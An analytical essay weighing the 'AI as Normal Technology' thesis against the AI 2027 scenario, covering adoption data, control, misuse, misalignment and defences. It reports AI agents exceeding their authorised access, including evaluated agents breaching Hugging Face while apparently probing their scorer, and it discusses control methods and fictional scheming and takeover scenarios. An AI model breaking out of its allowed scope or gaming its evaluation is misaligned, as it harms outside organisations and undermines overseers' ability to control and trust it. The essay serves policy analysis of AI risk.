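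Their thesis is that a long chain of events lies between a more capable model and any change in society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They think the benefits and harms come when someone deploys AI, so they want policy to focus more on deployment than on the speed of research.

They then extended this argument to recursive self-improvement, the loop that drives *AI 2027*. They don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, and improving its design wouldn't remove them. For example, a better algorithm wouldn't make a clinical trial finish early or give the system access to records that a company refuses to share.

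A little arithmetic shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose each round of progress takes R years of research inside the laboratory and F years of trials and use outside it. If AI makes the research s times faster and leaves the rest alone, progress as a whole speeds up by

(R + F) / (R/s + F)

If a cycle takes a year of research and a year of work outside the laboratory, making the research 50 times faster makes the whole cycle only about twice as fast. If the outside work takes one month, the same improvement makes the cycle about ten times as fast. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the overall speedup depends almost entirely on how much of the work has to happen outside the laboratory.

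F is large for a medical device or a self-driving car, but it may be small for AI research. A researcher can test a new training method on the company's own machines and check the score, without involving a hospital or regulator. *AI 2027* assumes roughly this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that good scores are a poor guide to whether a system is useful, so meaningful progress will still have to wait for real-world use. They also think AI researchers are far from building self-improving systems, and that the field may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives.

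### Adoption and productivity in 2026

The broadest American figures come from the Census Bureau's survey of firms, which is discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) had put the share at around 7%, but that figure may come from a differently worded question, so the jump from 7% to 18% is an unreliable measure of growth.

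New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by a constant factor. The rise of four points in eight months took the odds from 0.22 to 0.28. If they keep growing at that rate, half of American firms will use AI in a little over three years and 80% in about seven. That would be much faster than the spread of electricity and much slower than anything in *AI 2027*, but two data points can't support a serious forecast, and the curve could bend either way. The figures also cover only early adoption, since a firm that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business.

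Counting firms also understates how many people work with AI, because large firms adopt it more often than small ones. According to Anthropic's report, 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the 2023 share, and AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took around five years to reach. Anthropic sells AI, and its figures may count employees who tried it only once. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is spreading no faster than earlier technologies.

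Data on software support the slow view better, because they let us compare AI's effect at each stage from writing code to reaching customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Programmers were already among the heaviest users of AI, and their field has few of the legal obstacles found in medicine, so even more of the gain may be lost in hospitals and courts.

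But early figures for electricity would have looked much the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that weak productivity data could mean either that integration really is slow or that AI is at the bottom of a J-curve, in which firms spend years reorganising before the gains show up in the statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor can say they expected the current numbers in either case, but in the second, a steep rise in productivity may follow.

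Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to the self-improvement loop in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model ended much the same way. This fits the view that carrying out experiments is easier to automate than deciding what a good result would be. But the study covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. Narayanan and Kapoor also list an essay on the case studies among their own team's research, so the evidence doesn't come from a neutral party.

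Their opponents like to cite the growth of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* treats this as clear evidence of fast adoption and argues that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with services that were harder to adopt at first. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Spotify initially required an invitation. They add that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Its growth had slowed, but doubling in a year is still fast for most products.

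Their stronger reply is that having access to a tool differs from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as proof that progress depends on product design. But it also poses a problem for their argument, because one update removed a barrier that had lasted for months, without users having to learn anything new or change their habits.

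Hospitals show a similar mixture. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter that relays a trade-press roundup from 2026, reports about 250 active AI tools at CommonSpirit Health, an American chain of more than 150 hospitals. AI has reached hospitals without a delay of decades, though many medical uses are mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a survey in which most doctors said they used AI counted the transcription of dictated notes. Only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The number of tools is therefore weak evidence of how far medicine has changed unless we also know what they do.

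Measures of what AI can do have risen much faster than any measure of its use. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Six months later, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. A later correction cut recent values by up to 20% but did not change the trend. These results are evidence against a stall in capabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect one. A system that fails at half of such tasks still has the reliability problem they describe.

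The laboratories' reports about their own work pose a bigger problem for the thesis. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026. In a post that September, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

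No outsider has checked these figures, and both companies gain from seeming to be ahead. Writing code and leading research are also measures of activity, and the software study shows how much greater the gains in activity can be than the gains in results. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even if the ratings of Claude are too high, looks nothing like the adoption curve for American firms. The rise occurred at an organisation that invents the technology, builds the product and uses it on its own work.

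### Ways around the brakes

One objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. Electricity could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent might read a company's files, ask its staff how things work and fit itself into the existing routine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this argument to proponents of rapid diffusion, who think sufficiently capable systems will learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. A reader of *Lab vs. Life* suggested that, since a teenager learns to drive in a few tens of hours, self-driving cars may have spread slowly only because the technology wasn't good enough yet.

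Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. This is convincing for some barriers but much less so for others. An AI that learns like a new employee could pick up tacit knowledge and do the work of the engineers OpenAI now sends to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. But it could not grant itself a medical licence, change the law on liability or make a hospital board less cautious. If the objection is right, the slow stages would shrink until mostly legal and political delays remained. Those can last for decades, as air traffic control shows, but plenty of work in marketing, software and finance has few of them.

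Not every existing firm has to adapt, either. In February 2026 the trading company Citadel Securities argued that adoption of a technology need not compound even if the technology can improve itself, because people and institutions change slowly. The obvious reply is Schumpeterian displacement, which appears in the title of a blog post on the argument, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). The economist Joseph Schumpeter described how new firms drive out old ones, and a company built around AI from the start has no old routines to change. In the extreme case, AI systems would run most of such a company themselves. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Uber, which ignored taxi laws and won customers anyway, and countries with light regulation, which could play the same role.

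*The Deployment Wall* (2026) — 

a framework for companies that deploy AI — helps to explain why this could matter. Every firm can now buy much the same models, so differences in results have to come from how well each firm absorbs them. Firms that are good at it can take customers from the rest, and average adoption would then rise without most managers learning anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that recklessness will be bad for business. A company that hands its decisions to poorly controlled AI will make expensive mistakes, and liability, regulation and wary customers will add to the cost. That may hold where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to trace to the company, but it is less reassuring where the harm falls on someone else or takes years to appear. New firms, however, would still need permits, suppliers and customers who trust them, which would slow adoption. Owners could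 build new factories around electric motors too, yet the switch to electric power took decades. If new firms did displace old ones, adoption would probably be uneven, with very fast change in lightly regulated trades and little elsewhere.

The most serious objection is that a laboratory can use AI internally without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The first four links of *AI 2027* hardly depend on the wider economy, and would lead to the same point even if farmers and hospitals ignored AI completely.

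Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a system developed in isolation will lack the knowledge that comes from real use, and so will be less powerful outside the laboratory than its scores suggest. This is a stronger reason to doubt that Agent-5 could run a country than to doubt that AI could speed up AI research, since that research happens in the laboratory. Their principle that harms arise at deployment offers little reassurance either, because a model that writes most of a company's code is already deployed there, with access to valuable systems. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't show whether the company could keep such a model under control, which the other half of their essay discusses.

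### What could refute a "very weak claim"?

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Its core claim is that AI affects society through use, that use spreads in stages, and that people can influence each stage. Evidence against this is hard to imagine. *AI 2027* is compatible with it, since even in that scenario the AI needs officials who defer to it and factories full of robots before it can kill anyone.

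*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that still counts as normal technology, the term excludes very little. Such a future also comes close to the final step of the doom scenario, in which people hand over decisions and can no longer take them back.

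Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription, and a prescription can't be false. They allow that human choices could produce very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. So if governments dropped their safeguards and AI spread within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored the prescription. Anyone forecasting the effects of a choice has to specify the choice, but making the forecast conditional in this way means that its failure would not necessarily show the thesis to be wrong.

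The essay does make some claims that could turn out wrong, including its loose prediction of "decades" and its claim that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. They refuse to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They do plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They say that if AI crossed one of its thresholds, this would not by itself refute them, but it would put their claims about outside barriers under much greater strain.

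A test of the timing claim would need to follow a field through all four stages. "Decades" would be hard to defend if a few heavily regulated professions had each reorganised their work around a new AI method, changed their liability rules and shown large gains in output within three or four years of the method's appearance. Another year of weak productivity figures would prove little, because the main events in *AI 2027* also happen before the wider economy has caught up.

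The two accounts differ most on what happens inside AI laboratories. If research there became ten times faster while the share of firms using AI rose by only six percentage points a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy, but society would not have the decades of warning that make their forecast reassuring.

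## Accidents, misuse and control if AI is a normal technology

The second half of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about the risks of AI far more advanced than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in charge of such AI without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They discuss five dangers: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and systemic harms, such as inequality, that damage a society without any single catastrophe.

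### Intelligence, power and supervision

Forecasts of superintelligence often rank species on a scale of intelligence and then place AI far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale is a mistake because what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another of these tools, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than people using it.

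Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a process with two steps. AI systems would become capable enough to gain a lot of power, then use it in ways nobody could stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so they want to prevent the first step by limiting what a system can reach and do. They say doom forecasters are pessimistic about such limits and rely on alignment to keep powerful systems from acting against people.

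*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, argues that one could dismiss size in the same way, since it also has several dimensions, yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is a confused idea. It is weaker against the argument about power, because a brilliant system with no access to money, machines or networks could do very little. But that argument only works if people withhold access, and companies build AI agents so that they can act on other systems.

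A system might also talk people into giving it access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests that involve small gifts to charity, which people often make willingly.

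Limiting AI's power takes human work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking what it does. They compare this to the change brought by the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual, but machines took over much of that labour, and factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines and dealing with breakdowns.

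They don't want a person to approve every action, because that would cancel most of the benefit of automation. Either the person would start to approve actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer methods from other branches of engineering, such as audits before release, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Another is "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also monitor more capable ones.

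They expect market forces to drive most of this, but they also expect competition to eliminate the most careful form of supervision because it is slow. Both can be true if the most profitable level of control is somewhere between none and the most careful supervision, but that level may not be safe.

The *AI 2027* team agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and in the slowdown ending of their scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. They doubt it would work later. They compare control methods to ordinary computer security, which stops petty criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Organisations facing such an opponent also have to make sure their staff are loyal, and the equivalent of loyalty in an AI system is alignment.

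### Accidents and arms races

In an accident, an AI system fails to work as its makers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that build and use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little incentive. They admit this could fail. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, a malfunction could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later collapse would be little comfort. They see the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that example.

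Competition could also weaken the incentive to be careful. An arms race here means that rivals deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, and careful ones lose to reckless ones. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines had similar races. They could neglect safety because the consequences fell on other people, such as workers and customers. The races ended once regulators made the companies bear those consequences through inspections, liability or labelling.

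Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, and it leads the field in safety outcomes. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause commercial success, though a handful of companies is limited evidence for that. They also acknowledge that they don't yet know what consequences Tesla will face for its aggressive approach.

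They also give social media as a counterexample. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond to the possible harms. A car crash can quickly be traced to the car's manufacturer, but researchers still dispute which social ills the algorithms caused. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI races happen within particular sectors and need rules specific to each. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

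"AI as Normal Technology" extends the argument to countries. An accident with civilian AI mostly hurts the country that allowed it, so a government has no obvious reason to compete by being careless. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, whose dangers were local and provoked a backlash in many places. Rivalry with China had not stopped Americans from trying to regulate AI either. State legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone. The paper concedes that a government in a great-power conflict might accept more accidents at home to help its industry win, but it reports no sign of this as of April 2025.

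This argument is about how countries use AI, but the governments in *AI 2027* are racing to develop the strongest model. Neither is trying to get ahead by relaxing safety rules for AI in its hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that talk of a race between the United States and China is mostly about development. They worry less about that race because they think harm comes from use.

### What the military exclusion leaves out

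Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is an area of concern, but they exclude it because they say it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that need a deeper analysis. They also leave cyberattacks on foreign countries out of their discussion of races, because they count these as misuse.

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) addresses military use, which *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy writing in a personal capacity, argues that the forces that slow civilian adoption are weak or even reversed in the military. A commander who fears that the enemy already has a tool will adopt it before it is proven, whereas a hospital would wait. Taxpayers pay for projects that fail, and errors may harm civilians near the fighting. Secrecy also hides mistakes that a judge or a customer would notice in civilian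 life.

Sullivan's clearest evidence is the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, in which officials say that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Units whose exercises don't make meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources. In mid-2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan adds that AI tools helped Israeli forces increase the number of targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, though outsiders cannot tell how accurate the tools were.

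A strategy shows what officials ordered, not necessarily what units do, and adopting AI quickly doesn't mean losing control of it. Still, this looks very much like the haphazard rush that Narayanan and Kapoor had not seen a year earlier.

Leaving out military AI affects the rest of the argument. Armed forces buy models from the same few companies as everyone else, so military demand can affect how fast those companies develop AI for all their customers. The argument that accidents stay local also fails in war, where the victims may live in another country. The AI Futures Project says its case rests mostly on adoption by AI laboratories, government and the military, while most of the evidence for slow adoption comes from hospitals, courts and ordinary firms.

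If civilian AI is like nuclear power and military AI is like nuclear weapons, we should expect a race in military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss. To replace a scenario driven by state rivalry, they would need to explain why Washington and Beijing might hold back when military advantage is at stake, and they don't. Their forecast could be right about civilian life and still give no reason to doubt the fourth link of *AI 2027*, the race that prevents a pause.

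### Misuse, misalignment and systemic harm

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that people who misuse AI don't have to wait for slow institutions. The slow adoption they expect therefore doesn't protect against misuse.

Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, because the harm comes from how the sender combines steps that look innocent separately. They conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable, although it does hinder casual offenders. The main defences have to be email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already exist because human criminals made them necessary.

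In misalignment, unlike in an accident, the system does what its instructions or design require, but these don't match what people wanted. The standard thought experiment is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible, whatever else that destroys. Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on the same outer defences against misalignment as against misuse. For example, protecting a hospital's computers well makes it safer from attacks by both people and programs.

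They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the five risks, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, they argue, because we can't learn how history will turn out by observing more.

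The AI Futures Project considers this distinction incoherent. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, also disagree about the chance of nuclear war before 2050, with a quarter putting it below 16% and a quarter above 40%. The project also compares the category to the early-2020 view that a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about. The distinction may be useful for choosing what to research, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. But it doesn't justify delaying preparations, since the research may finish too late.

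The fifth category covers the harms that often follow when companies deploy a new technology for profit, above all inequality. The safeguard is to keep power and resources from concentrating, often by making powerful AI more widely available. The law professor Paul Ohm, in a largely favourable review for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and pay too little attention to how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful. He finds the remedies in their recent essays, such as research funding and early-warning systems, mild for a problem he traces to a small number of investors.

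### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's effects on jobs but thinks the dangers may justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor use three criteria to judge how extraordinary a measure is: whether it restricts people before any harm has occurred, whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification has to be.

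They think nonproliferation would end up meeting all three. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. Even these controls would fail if someone then found a much cheaper way to train models.

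They also point to the 1990s, when the American government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually reversed the policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This example shows that governments can be wrong to restrict a technology, but it doesn't show whether they would be wrong to restrict AI.

Under a policy of resilience, by contrast, governments would pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. Narayanan and Kapoor note that internet users coped with new kinds of attack through better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. They admit the transition was painful and that teenagers took major websites offline.

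A simple calculation shows how the two policies work together. Suppose attackers get a new ability m months after defenders do, and defenders need d months to fix their systems. The dangerous period then lasts d − m months. To use invented numbers, if repairs take 24 months and restrictions delay attackers by 4, the period lasts 20 months. Doubling the delay reduces it to 16 months, while halving the repair time reduces it to 8. This is why someone who thinks restrictions delay attackers by only a few months would spend most of the effort on repairs.

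The same calculation poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. By their own theory, hospitals and public agencies adopt new tools slowly, so d will be large where defences are weakest. They recognise that such institutions are at risk and that the American government has done little about it. Resilience requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of local organisations to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They sensibly want governments to become better at ordinary policymaking, but the next few generations of models may arrive first.

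Some policies make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that both sides support transparency requirements, audits, and legal protection for researchers who test AI for safety, but that as of May they had seen no concrete federal action on any of them. They also regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Someone who fears misaligned AI would also want these tests, because they may show what a model does when its instructions conflict with its goal.

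### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then revealed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

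In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the July breach was partly an accident, because the agents' isolation failed, and partly misalignment, because the agents pursued their task in a way nobody intended. Their essay had classed an agent escaping and copying itself as misalignment. The breach makes the early steps towards catastrophic misalignment look less speculative than they did in 2025, but it doesn't refute the essay, which called only the catastrophic kind speculative.

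Doom forecasters have good reason to cite this breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which resembles the information-gathering habit that Agent-3 acquires during training in *AI 2027*. The breach also happened during an evaluation, before any customer was involved, at a company with more AI expertise than almost any other. If OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' work, a typical company's monitoring would probably do worse.

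But trying to understand a scorer is very different from having lasting, hidden plans like Agent-4's, and the victim disclosed the breach publicly within days. Someone who sees AI as normal technology can describe the breach as a security failure with familiar remedies, such as better isolation, narrower access and faster monitoring. It also had consequences for the companies. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a senator opened an investigation. According to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor regard an early period of chaos over safety, before regulation catches up, as normal for a new technology.

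The months after the breach gave both sides more evidence. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent reached an outside service, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), so the earlier remedies had evidently not been enough. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this decision, since they expect poorly controlled AI to be bad business.

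Better evidence would show whether safeguards are improving faster than the danger is growing. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that an early version of OpenAI's Astra model completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The testers had switched off OpenAI's protective filters, so the result describes the model without some of its outer defences. If real use followed the same pattern, the share of attacks those defences let through would have to fall to about a fifth of its earlier level just to keep the number of breaches constant. The test reflects the model's skill as well as its inclination to attack, and results from a single simulation may not carry over to real use, but it shows how much the case for control depends on the outer defences continuing to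 improve.

The May 2026 essay came out two months before the breach and deals with people who misuse AI, so it does not discuss agents that attack without human instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor's site lists selected essays up to August 2026, and none of the titles mentions the breach, though the two men may have commented on it elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor's three criteria can still be applied to rules on how laboratories test their agents. Before July, such rules would have been largely precautionary. Now harm has occurred, and the rules would restrict the companies whose agents caused it. If Congress passed them in the usual way, they would no longer be extraordinary by any of the three criteria, though Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still prefer rules on use. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national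 AI safety rules* (2026). Later that month, the President and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

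## Many rival AI systems and stronger defences

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to strengthen their defences. Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a case for hope in *My response to AI 2027* that does not depend on having that long. He doubts that superhuman AI will arrive by 2027, but grants it for the sake of argument. He objects that in *AI 2027* the leading AI becomes almost all-powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve.

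Buterin thinks this contradicts the scenario's timeline, in which medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. People in such a world would also have better vaccines, sensors and software. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters. He is therefore disputing the last step, in which humans lose control for good.

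Other critics reach a similar view through economics. They expect AIs to trade, pay for what they use and restrain one another. Both versions hold only if rival AIs have similar abilities, defences are ready in time, people can survive the failures, and AIs don't join forces against humans.

### Surviving an engineered plague

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin proposes several layers of protection. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean indoor air. Constant testing would tell people within hours that they were infected, and genetic sequencing would detect unknown viruses. New treatments would strengthen the immune system.

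He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. He says a cut in that range would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. But a measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut would not be enough.

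Coverage matters even more. Suppose a share c of transmission happens in places with these protections, and each patient would infect R₀ people without them. With an 18-fold cut in the protected places, each patient infects

R = R₀ × (1 − c + c/18)

people, and the outbreak shrinks only if R is below 1. If R₀ is 3, roughly the figure for the original COVID virus, the protections have to cover about 71% of transmission. If R₀ is 15, they have to cover about 99%. Fitting out offices and hospitals but not homes and buses might stop the milder disease but not the other.

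Buterin concedes that people may not be able to deploy some of these measures quickly in today's world, but he replies that *AI 2027* describes a different world, where robots able to build factories everywhere could also install lamps. This is a fair reply for an attack in 2030, but not for one a few years earlier by a person using a weaker AI.

In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (March 2026), the economist Noah Smith told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he now put the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%, ten times his earlier figure. Shapira puts the chance of doom at about 50%. Smith still thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to kill people. He raised his estimate because of how powerful AI agents could become while still obeying whoever gave the orders. In his example, an angry teenager gets round an agent's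 safeguards, has it design a hundred deadly variants of COVID and order them from a laboratory, then spreads them himself.

Smith's 10% is a guess. He pressed several chatbots until their estimates rose from 1.5% to 10%, and noticed that one group of forecasters clustered around the same number. He says he is no expert in biology and would lower the figure if someone showed that such a virus was very hard to make. The current balance between attack and defence in biology is therefore uncertain, and Buterin's multipliers are also guesses.

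Buterin thinks a high chance that some people would survive an attack would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't claim that his defences would save everyone. This would work only if the survivors could still do the AI serious damage. It wouldn't deter Smith's teenager, who wants to die along with everyone else.

For that reason, Buterin sets three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence. He thinks the first may or may not be met, depending on what governments choose over the next few years, and argues that the other two are achievable.

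### Software that resists attack

Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, although many security professionals think defenders can only patch bugs as they appear. He argues that an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage at first. Once developers have one too, they can run it before they release a program, fix the bugs it finds and formally verify the result. His evidence that bugs are becoming rarer is thin, because it is a trend line from an AI research tool, based on the assumption that developers use the best security techniques.

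In 2025 Vitalik Buterin expected two kinds of bug to survive: those that arise because people can't state exactly what they want, and those in parts of a program that don't affect security. He thought neither would threaten the systems that keep people alive. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that by September 2026 he was saying that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something, and that developers now need to verify whole programs, including the parts they consider harmless.

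Buterin still calls cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided that people do the work. He was replying to Shapira, who had claimed that AI would undermine Bitcoin's security and could halve its price within two years. Buterin holds almost 90% of his wealth in cryptocurrency and would lose heavily if he were wrong, so his confidence is sincere, though hardly impartial.

Even if whole-program verification proves that a program uses a cipher correctly, someone may still be able to break the cipher. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports Buterin's concern that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private messages.

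Attackers may also do a lot of harm before better software replaces the old. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the "probably worst day in cybersecurity history" in *AI #191*. A leak exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was available, and several unrelated incidents happened at the same time. He thought many small websites would never recover. The episode shows how much security depends on thousands of website owners installing a fix, whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

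It doesn't refute Buterin's long-run claim, because most websites don't run verified software. Repeated break-ins at fully verified systems, through attacks their specifications didn't cover, would be much better evidence against that claim.

### An adviser on the user's side

An AI might not have to beat these defences if it could persuade people not to build them. To guard against this, Buterin wants a more fragmented internet, so that no single system controls what everyone reads. He also wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. A superhuman persuader would then face people with an adviser only slightly less capable than itself. In Taiwan, an app called Message Checker already scans for dubious links and rumours on the user's phone.

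He admits that universal adoption would be very hard within a few years, and suggests it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key staff at companies, many of whom already consult several AIs. But in *AI 2027*, these are the people who come to defer to Agent-5. In the scenario's race ending, nobody has learned how to make an advanced AI loyal to its user, so a second adviser might mislead them too.

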